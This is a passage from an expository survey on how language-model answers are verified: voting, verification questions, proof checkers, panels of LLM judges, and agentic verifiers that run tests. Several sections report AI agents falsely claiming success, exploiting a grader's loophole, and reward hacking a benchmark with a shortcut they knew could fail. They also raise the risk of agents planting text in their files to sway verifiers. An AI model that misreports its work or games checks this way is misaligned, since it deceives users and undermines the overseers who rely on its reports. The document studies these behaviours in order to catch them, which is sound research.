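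Huang, Chen and colleagues tested voting on GSM8K problems with an early version of GPT-3.5. The model solved 76.7% of the problems with one sample, 82.5% with a vote among three and 88.2% with a vote among nine. When three copies of the model debated one another's answers, they solved only 83.0% with nine responses, fewer than voting did with the same number.

Sampling a model repeatedly shows how stable its answer is, but not whether the answer is correct. Suppose someone asks a model nine times when the imaginary Ostrey Bridge opened. If the model never learned the date, it may give six or seven different years, a sign that it is guessing. If its training data repeated a wrong date, such as 1913, all nine answers may be 1913, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

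*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* makes the same distinction. Its method detects "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D. The method isn't meant to catch errors that a model makes consistently because it was trained on bad data.

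On many questions, the model's answers fall between a pure guess and a fixed error, and voting amplifies whichever answer it tends to give. If a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a majority of nine independent samples is right 73% of the time. If the model is right 30% of the time, the majority is right only 10% of the time. Voting also needs short answers that a program can match, such as numbers or names, rather than proofs, since two correct proofs of the same theorem may have almost no sentences in common.

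### Asking verification questions

Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, developed at Meta, has the model test its draft with specific questions:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers each question, in the best versions without seeing the draft.
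4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the model's draft includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where Clinton was born, the model answers Chicago, so the final list leaves her out. The procedure therefore corrects the answer with facts that the model learned in training but didn't use in the draft.

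When Llama 65B, an early open model, listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right. When it answered verification questions about the same people one at a time, it was right about 70% of the time. Chain-of-Verification cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but also cut the number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. In biographies, the share of facts that Wikipedia supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average length fell from 16.6 facts to 12.3. On average, each biography lost about four unsupported facts and half a supported one.

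Hiding the draft matters because a model that can see its earlier mistake tends to repeat it. Open questions like "Where was Clinton born?" also work better than yes-or-no questions like "Was Clinton born in New York?", because models tended to agree with the yes-or-no version whether the fact in it was right or wrong. No wording can help a model recall something it never learned, and on very rare facts, PerplexityAI, which searches the web, still did better than Llama with Chain-of-Verification.

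### Models trained to check their own proofs

Models have also had trouble judging their own mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. The researchers changed this through training.

Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound but with minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The team then trained a verifier by rewarding it for scores close to the mathematicians'. The verifier could still get the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while citing faults that didn't exist, so the team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real.

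They then trained the proof-writing model to assess its own proofs. Its reward was 0.76 times the score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If the model wrote a worthless proof, it received up to 0.24 for correctly describing the faults and nothing for calling the proof perfect.

The finished model wrote many proofs for each problem, checked each one 64 times, and kept revising the best until one passed all 64 checks or it had done 16 rounds. Mathematicians who marked the results found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that much smaller models trained to check their own solutions also became good at checking other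 models' work.

NVIDIA's system for the 2026 olympiad worked in a similar way and scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the system's verifiers were wrong. The system used three versions of one model: the general release, one with further training by reinforcement learning, and one fine-tuned on examples of proofs and assessments. The last two each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. The team measured the error rates on 300 proofs, many of them hard to judge, treating the marks of a jury of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) as correct.

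| Verifier | Full marks needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 77.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 35.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 30.9% |
| Last two together | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 18.7% |
| Last two together | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 40.6% |

Under the strict rule, acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by about 17, compared with 2.4 for the general release alone. However, the system also rejects four out of five correct proofs. This is tolerable in a search because rejected proofs stay in the pool for revision. The factor of 17 is a rough estimate, since the strict rule accepted only two of the wrong proofs.

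One of these two had only a minor formal gap, but the other deserved no points. It relied on a false symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. All three versions of the model gave it full marks eight times out of eight.

The true error rates may be higher than the table shows, because the answer key also came from models and would miss any mistake they share with the verifiers. This happened at the olympiad itself, where the system's verifiers and the jury both put its total at about 32 points because they gave too much credit on two problems for which the official graders awarded one point each. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 48 olympiad solutions, many with planted errors, and found that models are not yet as reliable as people at grading proofs. Two human experts' grades were within one point of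 each other on 85% of the solutions, and no model agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with each other.

### Is self-checking circular?

Huang, Chen and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right answer in the first place. This objection is strong when the model lacks a fact or has learned it wrongly. A model that has learned the wrong opening date for the Ostrey Bridge will probably approve that date on review, repeat it in nine samples and give it again when asked a verification question.

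But the objection assumes that a first answer already uses everything the model knows and can work out. The list of politicians shows that it may not. And a model can check its solution to a satisfiability problem against each clause only after proposing that solution. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate the tasks in one benchmark by how easily someone could check an answer. Self-review tended to help more on tasks rated easier to check (the correlation was 0.65). On tasks that were rated hard to check and needed little reasoning, such as recommending films, it made almost no difference or did harm.

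The check is also not circular when training has supplied outside information. Shao and colleagues used mathematicians' scores to train their model, which could then apply human judgement to proofs that no mathematician had seen.

Self-checking can become circular again if the model keeps revising until its own grader is satisfied. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, describe how a wrong proof can improve on the surface with each round of criticism until the grader treats its fatal flaw as a minor slip. They cite an earlier system whose grader gave perfect marks to solutions for 28 of 30 hard problems, although most of the solutions were completely wrong. (The solver had partly exploited a loophole in the grader's instructions.)

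Their remedy uses the same model but changes its context. The system picks a claim the proof depends on, removes the rest of the proof, and has fresh copies of the model try to prove both the claim and its opposite. If a copy proves the opposite, the original argument fails. With this and other changes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.7% on the same 30 problems, up from 23.8% for a single attempt. An automatic grader marked the answers using reference solutions. The system also made many more attempts, so the gain can't all be attributed to fresh contexts.

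### Asking a second model

A second model may know things the first doesn't, particularly if another company trained it on different data. It also has its own biases. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, list three from earlier research: LLM judges can favour an answer because of its position in a list, because it is long, or because they wrote it.

Another bias arises even when a judge assesses only correctness. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, graded models on multiple-choice questions, using a judge model's own answers as the key. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, and rejects the right answer to any question it gets wrong. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

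Models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some of this difference is to be expected, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. However, more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A strong judge should make fewer mistakes than a weak one, but the mistakes it does make are more likely to match those of a strong model it is checking.

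### Nine judges, two effective votes

If judges made their mistakes independently, a large panel could be very accurate even if its members were mediocre. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers. In the main experiment, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer.

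Kohli measured how far the judges' errors coincided. For two judges, a correlation of 1 means that they are wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 means that their errors coincide only as often as chance would produce. The average over all pairs was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. The average of k votes with correlation r fluctuates as much as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones, which here gives

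effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9% of the time. Choosing models from different companies wasn't enough to prevent shared errors, since the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

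People disagreed about many of the items, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel still amounted to only 2.7 votes. In a separate test, the judges chose the better of two replies, and the correct choices were fixed. The panel amounted to 2.0 votes there and was right 92.7% of the time, while its best member was right 95.5% of the time. A user would need labelled examples to identify the best member before switching to it.

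Correlation between judges' mistakes has a large effect even with only two judges. Suppose each accepts 20% of wrong answers, and a product accepts an answer only if both approve. If their mistakes were independent, 4% of wrong answers would get through. With a correlation of 0.391, the share is 0.2² + 0.391 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 10%. Adding the second judge therefore about halves the false acceptance rate instead of cutting it to a fifth.

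A different kind of model may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch studied Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts without writing any reasoning. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

### Comparing reviews by the same and different models

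A second model can find errors that the first one misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Korean: Python code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks. Each contained five planted errors. Claude and three models from other companies reviewed them under ten conditions, in a total of 900 sessions.

Each piece received two reviews in the main comparison. Claude did the first in a fresh session, without seeing the conversation that produced the work, and found 56 of the 150 errors. A second review by Claude, also in a fresh session, brought the total to 64 (42.7%). When GPT-5.4 did the second review instead, the total was 85 (56.7%). The difference between the two totals is statistically significant.

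The reviewers were not equally able, so the improvement may not have come from using a different model. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as Claude found in two. On the 29 pieces where Song could make the comparison, one Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the outside reviewers, scored no higher than Claude did on its own work when Song took false alarms into account.

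The counts are uncertain. A program matched each review to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have missed some of what Claude found. Song chose the pairing after the experiment, and it was among the best available. Across all the runs, pairs of one Claude and one GPT-5.4 review found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The original output of the Claude reviews no longer exists. Song also excluded one run in which Claude reviewed its work in the original conversation, because the run's findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.

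The result also varied with the kind of work. When false alarms were taken into account, Claude did better than every outside model on the code but worse than all of them on the tutorials. Even the most successful pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

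## Verifiers that run tests and gather evidence

A second model that only reads an answer often can't tell whether a file has changed, a payment has gone through or a program runs. A transcript of an AI agent's work contains its messages, its commands and the replies it got, but the actual state of the system may differ from what the transcript suggests. An agentic verifier can check the system directly by opening the files, running the program or querying the database before it gives a verdict.

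Agents often report success when they have failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In a typical false success, an airline agent tells a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database shows neither. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and claimed success in 36% of those. This share was 45% for airline tasks and 48% for retail, but only 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the system. Because telecom was the only domain where the customer could do this, Advani can't say whether it explains the lower share.

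Advani then had five models judge a sample of the transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, even when given the full task specification. They tended to accept confident wording as evidence of success. Advani thinks they had enough information but failed to use it, so newer judges may do better than these models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

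Sometimes a verifier needs a fact that isn't in the agent's report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but the pull request it was supposed to update followed a branch in a different copy of the project. To catch this, a verifier has to look up which branch the pull request follows.

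Requiring agents to report their evidence helps when they can see that something went wrong. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models on tasks where a tool had visibly failed. The models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses by default, and in 0.8% when they had to report their evidence in a set format. The agent that pushed to the wrong branch had seen no such failure, so this requirement may not have helped.

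### Judging as a loop

In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) define the difference formally. An ordinary LLM judge computes a verdict J(x, C), where x is the work and C is the material supplied with it, such as the marking criteria. An agentic judge keeps a state s, which starts with x and C and records what the judge has found. Each step t has three parts:

1. The judge chooses an action a_t, using a policy π that depends on the current state s_t.
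2. The action returns an observation, o_t = Ω(a_t).
3. The judge updates its state: s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t).

When it stops, at step T, it gives the verdict g(s_T).

Suppose an agent has set up a booking service whose data must survive a restart. The judge stores a test booking, and the service confirms it. The judge then restarts the service and asks for the booking. If the booking is gone, the judge fails the agent's work. The judge's policy can be to follow a fixed checklist or to choose each check based on the last result.

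The definition also covers models that revise their verdicts after reading one another's objections, so a system can meet it without gathering outside evidence. Asking several judges for the same overall score and taking a vote does not qualify.

The survey compared five agentic judges with three ordinary reasoning judges on benchmarks of paired answers and found uneven gains. On RM-Bench, the agentic TIR-Judge scored 83.7%, the ordinary judges scored 70.4% to 73.9%, and the other four agentic judges scored 50.2% to 66.9%. On JudgeBench, the best ordinary judge scored 67.7% and the best agentic one 66.7%. The judges ran on different models, so the effect of the checking is hard to isolate. The benchmarks also consist of fixed texts, so there is often little outside the text for a judge to inspect.

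*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by having each model judge the same work with and without tools. The work consisted of 516 attempts at tasks involving web research, files, databases and office software. Scores are F1, which combines precision with the share of relevant cases found. With tools, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than two on databases. Tools didn't make up for every difference in ability, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without them, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. More reasoning didn't reliably help, as GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium effort and 73.8 at high.

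### Writing a useful test

An agentic verifier's evidence is only as reliable as its tests. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) recommends that tests of work on a computer system observe the result through the software itself. For the booking service, a client program should store a booking and read it back after a restart. Searching the configuration file for a particular setting would be worse because it would reject a correct solution that worked differently.

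The test should also fail on the system as it was before the agent started, and whenever the agent has skipped the key step. If the test passes on a service that loses its data at every restart, passing it doesn't show that data will survive a restart. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a related loophole, in which an agent takes credit for something that was already true. The paper's verifier looks for evidence that the agent made the change, and confirms that protected fields still have their old values.

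Tests also have to cover the whole request. In another case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, the task called for dropdown menus on a web page. The agent changed one form, and the project built without errors, but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes.

For a new request, the verifier may have to write the tests itself. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that does this from the task statement and the starting files, without a reference solution. In *VerifierBench* (2026), an agent writes a verifier and can try it on right and wrong solutions that it also writes. The benchmark then runs the verifier on hidden solutions. An agent that has misread the task will probably repeat the mistake in its own solutions, so trying the verifier on them won't reveal it.

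### How Agent-as-a-Verifier reaches a verdict

The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, published in November 2026, divides verification among six roles, each filled by a language model with its own instructions. An ordinary program coordinates the models and computes the verdict, so no model can issue a passing verdict.

1. The extractor splits the finished work into claims, much as a fact-checker splits a paragraph, and records which claims depend on which. It does this before any test runs, so the results can't influence the choice of claims.
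2. The compiler lists the conditions that each claim must meet. For the final outcome, it sees only the task and basic information about the starting state.
3. The critic looks for gaps in the list. It tries to imagine a case where every condition holds but the claim is false, or where the claim is true but a condition fails.
4. The oracle proposes a way to check each condition.
5. The executor runs the check and saves the evidence.
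6. The judger audits the evidence and can order the check to run again.

The second step keeps the agent from redefining its own task. If the booking agent reports that "all the provided tests pass", a verifier that reads this first may only check that claim. The compiler isn't given the report, so it must derive the requirement that bookings survive a restart from the original request. The critic might then find that a service could meet this condition by keeping old bookings but still refuse new ones, so another condition is needed.

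The system distinguishes evidence in the record of the agent's work from evidence in the files or software it delivered. A logged message that says "booking saved" is evidence of the first kind. It can't settle whether the booking is in the database now. The program computes the verdict on the final outcome by these rules:

| Results of the required checks | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least one conclusively shows a violation | Refuted |
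| All hold, with conclusive evidence that includes the delivered work | Verified |
| All hold, but some of the evidence is limited | Supported |
| Some can't run in the captured environment, and the rest hold | Partial |
| All hold, but the only evidence is the agent's record | Unverified |
| One crashes, times out or fails its audit, and none shows a violation | Unverified |

The program treats a crashed check as neither a pass nor a refutation. If it ignored crashes, an answer could pass without being tested, and the work that was hardest to test would pass most easily. But a crash isn't evidence of a fault in the work, because the bug may be in the check. The program also requires conclusive evidence for a refutation.

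A mistake in the agent's reasoning doesn't by itself show that the final outcome is wrong. For example, an agent may give a bad explanation of why the booking service works even though the service meets every condition in the request.

### Results and errors

The researchers tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They used five recorded attempts at each task and replayed the commands to recreate the files each attempt left. Every attempt passed the benchmark's tests on 50 tasks, and none passed on three, so the choice of attempt mattered only on the other 36.

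The system ranked a passing attempt first on 30 of the 36. A judge that scored transcripts with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so on 24. The scoring rule may explain some of this difference, because it gave credit if any attempt tied for first place had passed, and ties are more likely with the system's short list of verdicts than with the judge's finely graded scores. The transcript judge's best published setup, which used a different model, ranked a passing attempt first on about 28.

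The six misses had three causes. In two, the system verified a failing attempt because it used the agent's output as the standard of correctness. For example, it checked the contents of a recovered database against the copy the agent had repaired. In two more, it rejected the only passing attempt because it read the task too literally. One task named three software libraries, and the system rejected a program for also importing "sys", a standard part of Python. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks, one of which needed an image-recognition model that wasn't available.

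A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, corrected some errors of other kinds. On a task that asked for the document ranked fifth in similarity to a query, Luna had verified a wrong answer by relying on the agent's own ranking. Terra returned "partial" because it confirmed only what the record and the file contained. But Terra also accepted the circular database check and rejected the program that imported "sys".

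The verifier can also work alongside the agent. The agent submits claims as it goes, and the verifier returns any counterexample it finds. On two of the three benchmarks in this test, an agent that tried to finish without a certificate had to keep working, up to three times.

| Benchmark | Passed without the verifier | Passed with it | Tasks only the plain agent passed | Tasks only the verified agent passed |
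|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath sample (12 mathematics problems) | 8 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (87 tasks) | 63 | 73 | 6 | 16 |
| CyberGym subset (50 security tasks) | 37 | 45 | 3 | 11 |

On one mathematics problem, the agent's first answer was off by only about 10^−15, an error too small for an ordinary numerical calculation to detect. The verifier showed by analysis that the answer was wrong, and the agent then found the right one.

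The improvement appears on all three benchmarks, but the researchers ran each task only once per condition. If the verifier made no difference on Terminal-Bench, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6 would still occur about 5% of the time. The runs with the verifier also took about ten times as long. A plain agent given that much time might have solved more tasks too, and the researchers leave that comparison to future work. Checking a finished attempt takes tens of minutes, while the agent's own work took about three.

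### The eigenvector case

In one case, the verifier found a fault in a program that had received full marks on the benchmark. The task was to write fast code that takes any real matrix A up to 10 × 10 and finds an eigenvector for its eigenvalue of largest magnitude. An eigenvector is a nonzero vector v for which Av = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. The two sides of this equation had to agree within a small tolerance.

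For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the agent's code took a shortcut by calculating the eigenvalue λ and returning the vector (b, λ − a), scaled to length 1. This is correct in exact arithmetic when b isn't zero, but computers round numbers. After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one that broke the code, with a and b both about −5.4 × 10^23, c = −0.53 and d = 0.93.

The true λ differs from a by less than 1. At this size, neighbouring numbers in the computer's format are about 67 million apart, so the computer stores λ as exactly a. The code then computes λ − a = 0 and returns the vector (−1, 0). Multiplying the matrix by this vector gives a second entry of 0.53, but multiplying the vector by λ gives a second entry of 0, so the equation fails. Another standard formula, (λ − d, c), gives an acceptable answer for the same matrix, so the requirement could be met.

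The benchmark missed this because its two correctness tests checked only one random matrix per size, the same one in both tests. Its speed test ran 100 more per size but discarded the answers. As with the Pentium bug, ordinary random inputs were very unlikely to expose the fault.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* calls this reward hacking, meaning that the agent got full marks without doing what the task required. The task allowed a matrix whose entries differ by a factor of 10^24, and the agent delivered the shortcut even though one of its own stress tests had reported a failure on a 2 × 2 matrix. The term may still be a little harsh, since few users would enter a matrix with entries that far apart. The case also shows a problem with scoring verifiers against a benchmark, which would count this correct rejection as a mistake.

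### Checking the evidence separately

An agentic verifier can find the right file but misread it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SAURON, a system in which one model investigates and a separate component checks what it reports.

In one example, a user asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a report. The investigator finds that the saved report lists $1,147 for Amazon purchases, while the account data that the assistant retrieved lists $1,832.48. It submits each finding with its exact source location, which the evidence verifier then checks. The verifier compares exact values mechanically and sends claims that need interpretation to a model that receives only the claim and the cited passage. If the investigator says that the assistant emailed the report but cites a source that the verifier can't retrieve,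 the verifier rejects the claim. Only verified claims can support a verdict, and any requirement left undecided counts as unmet.

The main test used 100 assistant tasks with 2,586 requirements that people had already judged. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON scored an F1 of 0.96 at finding unmet requirements, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, an earlier agentic verifier, and 0.65 for Autorubric, a judge that read only the assistant's reply. SAURON cost about $3 per task, Gandalf $3.90 and Autorubric $0.76. Based on the published figures, SAURON accepted about 97% of the met requirements and 3% of the unmet ones, so its acceptance made the odds that a requirement was met roughly 30 times higher. But tasks averaged about 26 requirements each, and SAURON disagreed with the human judgments 65 times in total, or about twice for every three tasks.

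Sanayei and colleagues also planted faults in other runs and paired each faulty run with a clean one.

| Verifier | Planted faults caught | Clean runs flagged | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |
| Autorubric, reply only | 51% | 68% | $0.02 |
| Autorubric, with the full record | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Gandalf, standard setup | 52% | 43% | $0.67 |
| Gandalf, with the full record | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |

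Some of the faults were actions that appeared to change something but didn't, like the refund that never reached the database. Even with the full record, Gandalf and Autorubric flagged the clean versions of these runs more often than the faulty ones. SAURON caught every fault of this kind without a false alarm, by comparing the recorded actions with the final state.

The separate evidence check accounts for only part of SAURON's success. Removing it lowered F1 by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%, while removing access to the record of the assistant's actions lowered F1 by 0.15. For a user on a tight budget, access to both the record and the final state therefore matters more than double-checking each finding. Access isn't enough, though, since Gandalf with the full record had both and still missed a quarter of the planted faults.

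SAURON and the human judges differed over how to read the requirement, rather than over what the evidence showed, in all but three of the 65 disagreements. SAURON was stricter in 48 of them. The same tendency led Agent-as-a-Verifier to reject a program for importing "sys". All the assistant runs came from one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the planted faults may differ from those an agent would learn to hide. Sanayei and colleagues also warn that an agent could leave text in its files to sway the verifier.

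### Inspecting a live screen

Some agents operate a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing. Screenshots of their work can leave out the contents of a saved file or a setting in a closed menu. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides verification between two models, a judge and a probe. The judge writes three to five checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It sends the probe to inspect the live screen for the unresolved ones. The probe returns screenshots, and the judge decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

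Choosing the right check can save a lot of work. One task required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, as the judge, had the probe compare every slide, and the probe kept scrolling without settling the question. VeriCUA's trained judge had the probe look for a slide without notes, and one was enough to establish failure. On another task, the judge's instructions named the menu that contained the relevant setting, and the probe found the setting in two steps. Without the location, the probe took nine steps and never found the setting.

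Wang and colleagues trained the judge by comparing its verdicts with those of programs that inspect the actual outcome. A correct verdict earned 1 point without probing and 0.7 with it. A wrong one lost 0.7 without probing and 0.3 with it, and failing to reach a verdict lost 1. Let q be the chance that the judge is right from the screenshots alone, and r its chance of being right after probing. On average, stopping earns 1.7q − 0.7 and probing earns r − 0.3, so probing pays only if

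r > 1.7q − 0.4

If q is 70%, probing has to raise the judge's accuracy above 79% to be worthwhile. Once q exceeds about 82%, the judge earns more by stopping, even if probing would make it certain. This trade-off may suit a system that has to score thousands of training runs with little compute. Someone checking a bank transfer would want a much larger penalty for mistakes.

Averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks, the trained judge agreed with the outcome programs 74.08% of the time, compared with 68.72% for GPT-5.4 with two worked examples. The trained judge has only 4 billion parameters, and its probe used about half as much text and image data. The two were almost level on desktop tasks, at 82.00% and 81.40%, but the trained judge led by 11 points on mobile tasks. Probing raised the trained judge's agreement on desktop tasks from 74.09% to 82.00%. On web tasks, it was still wrong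 more than a third of the time.

Inspecting a live system can also change it. A probe might save an unfinished document, close a dialog box or send a draft. VeriCUA's probe has instructions not to save, edit or delete anything, but the model may not follow them, so they protect the system less than read-only access would. Wang and colleagues therefore recorded the true outcome before the probe began. A different system with the same name, described in *VeriCUA* (2026), can inspect a frozen snapshot of the machine. This protects the original, but a snapshot can't show whether an email arrived or whether an outside service accepted a payment.

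## Choosing among answers and declining to answer

A system can use a verifier's verdicts in three ways. It can have a model write several answers and return the one with the highest score. It can keep asking for new answers until one passes. Or it can abstain, returning no answer when the check fails. Abstaining gives the user fewer but more reliable answers than retrying. The same verifier can look good or bad depending on how the system uses its verdicts.

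### Retrying until an answer passes

Suppose half of a user's questions are easy and half are hard. The model is right on 90% of attempts at the easy questions and 5% of attempts at the hard ones. The verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows the average results for 1,000 questions of each kind.

| Attempts allowed | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Coverage | Precision |
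|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 105 | 53% | 90% |
| 2 | 1,074 | 187 | 63% | 85% |
| 5 | 1,176 | 367 | 77% | 76% |
| No limit | 1,334 | 666 | 100% | 67% |

With one attempt, the system leaves almost half of the questions unanswered. With no limit on attempts, it answers all of them but gets a third wrong. This gives 40% more right answers and more than six times as many wrong ones.

Retrying doesn't make the verifier worse on a particular question. Iyengar proves that the chance of returning a right answer to a question is the chance that at least one attempt passes, multiplied by the precision for that question, which is the same for every attempt. Here that precision is 99% for easy questions and 34% for hard ones. Overall precision falls because most easy questions pass on the first attempt, so the retries go mainly to hard questions. Answers that pass on the first attempt are right 90%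 of the time, compared with 60% for the second and 39% for the third. A system that returns an answer after several rejections should therefore tell the user about them.

### Checking the passes with stricter tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, were the first to carefully measure this effect. They had models write programs for two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and used the original tests as the verifier. They then ran the passing programs on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones.

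Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often. Even with unlimited attempts, many of the weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. The weaker models' higher failure rate is compatible with Iyengar's finding that a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs pass fixed tests, because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

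Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when errors do damage. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. When the penalty for an error was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though computing carried no penalty. When the penalty for errors was large enough, the best number of attempts was zero. In the example above, with the same 4-point penalty, allowing a second attempt would reduce the total score from 530 to 326.

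Much of the difference between weak and strong models came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would reduce that difference. The study used tests written by people, whereas a system handling a new request usually has to generate its own. The ceiling on accuracy disappears only if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. A proof assistant with a sound checker and an adequate specification comes close to meeting that condition, so retrying a proof takes computing time but doesn't add errors.

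The number of attempts also affects how strict the verifier should be. Iyengar examined a software agent whose patches a language model had scored. With one attempt per issue, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. Iyengar's planning method, designed to resolve as many issues as possible, used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Someone who would rather have no patch than a bad one might still want the verifier for a single attempt.

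### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, a system generates a fixed number of answers, N, and returns the best one instead of stopping at the first that passes. This works only if at least one answer is right and the verifier can identify it, and the second condition is often harder to meet. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems, at least one attempt was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%.

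Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call this difference the generation-verification gap. Their system, Weaver, tries to close it by combining many mediocre verifiers:

1. Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 answers to each question.
2. Up to 33 other models score every answer. Some are LLM judges, and others are reward models, which developers train to score text.
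3. Weaver turns the scores into yes-or-no votes and drops the least useful verifiers.
4. It estimates the error rates of the remaining verifiers from how often each pair agrees.
5. It uses these rates to calculate the probability that each answer is right, and returns the answer with the highest.

The fourth step works without a large answer key. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently, they agree more often than chance only to the extent that both can tell right answers from wrong ones. Weaver therefore gives more weight to a verifier that agrees with many others. It still needs a few labelled questions to estimate how often the answers are right.

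| Method of choosing | Average over four benchmarks | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9% | 81.0% |

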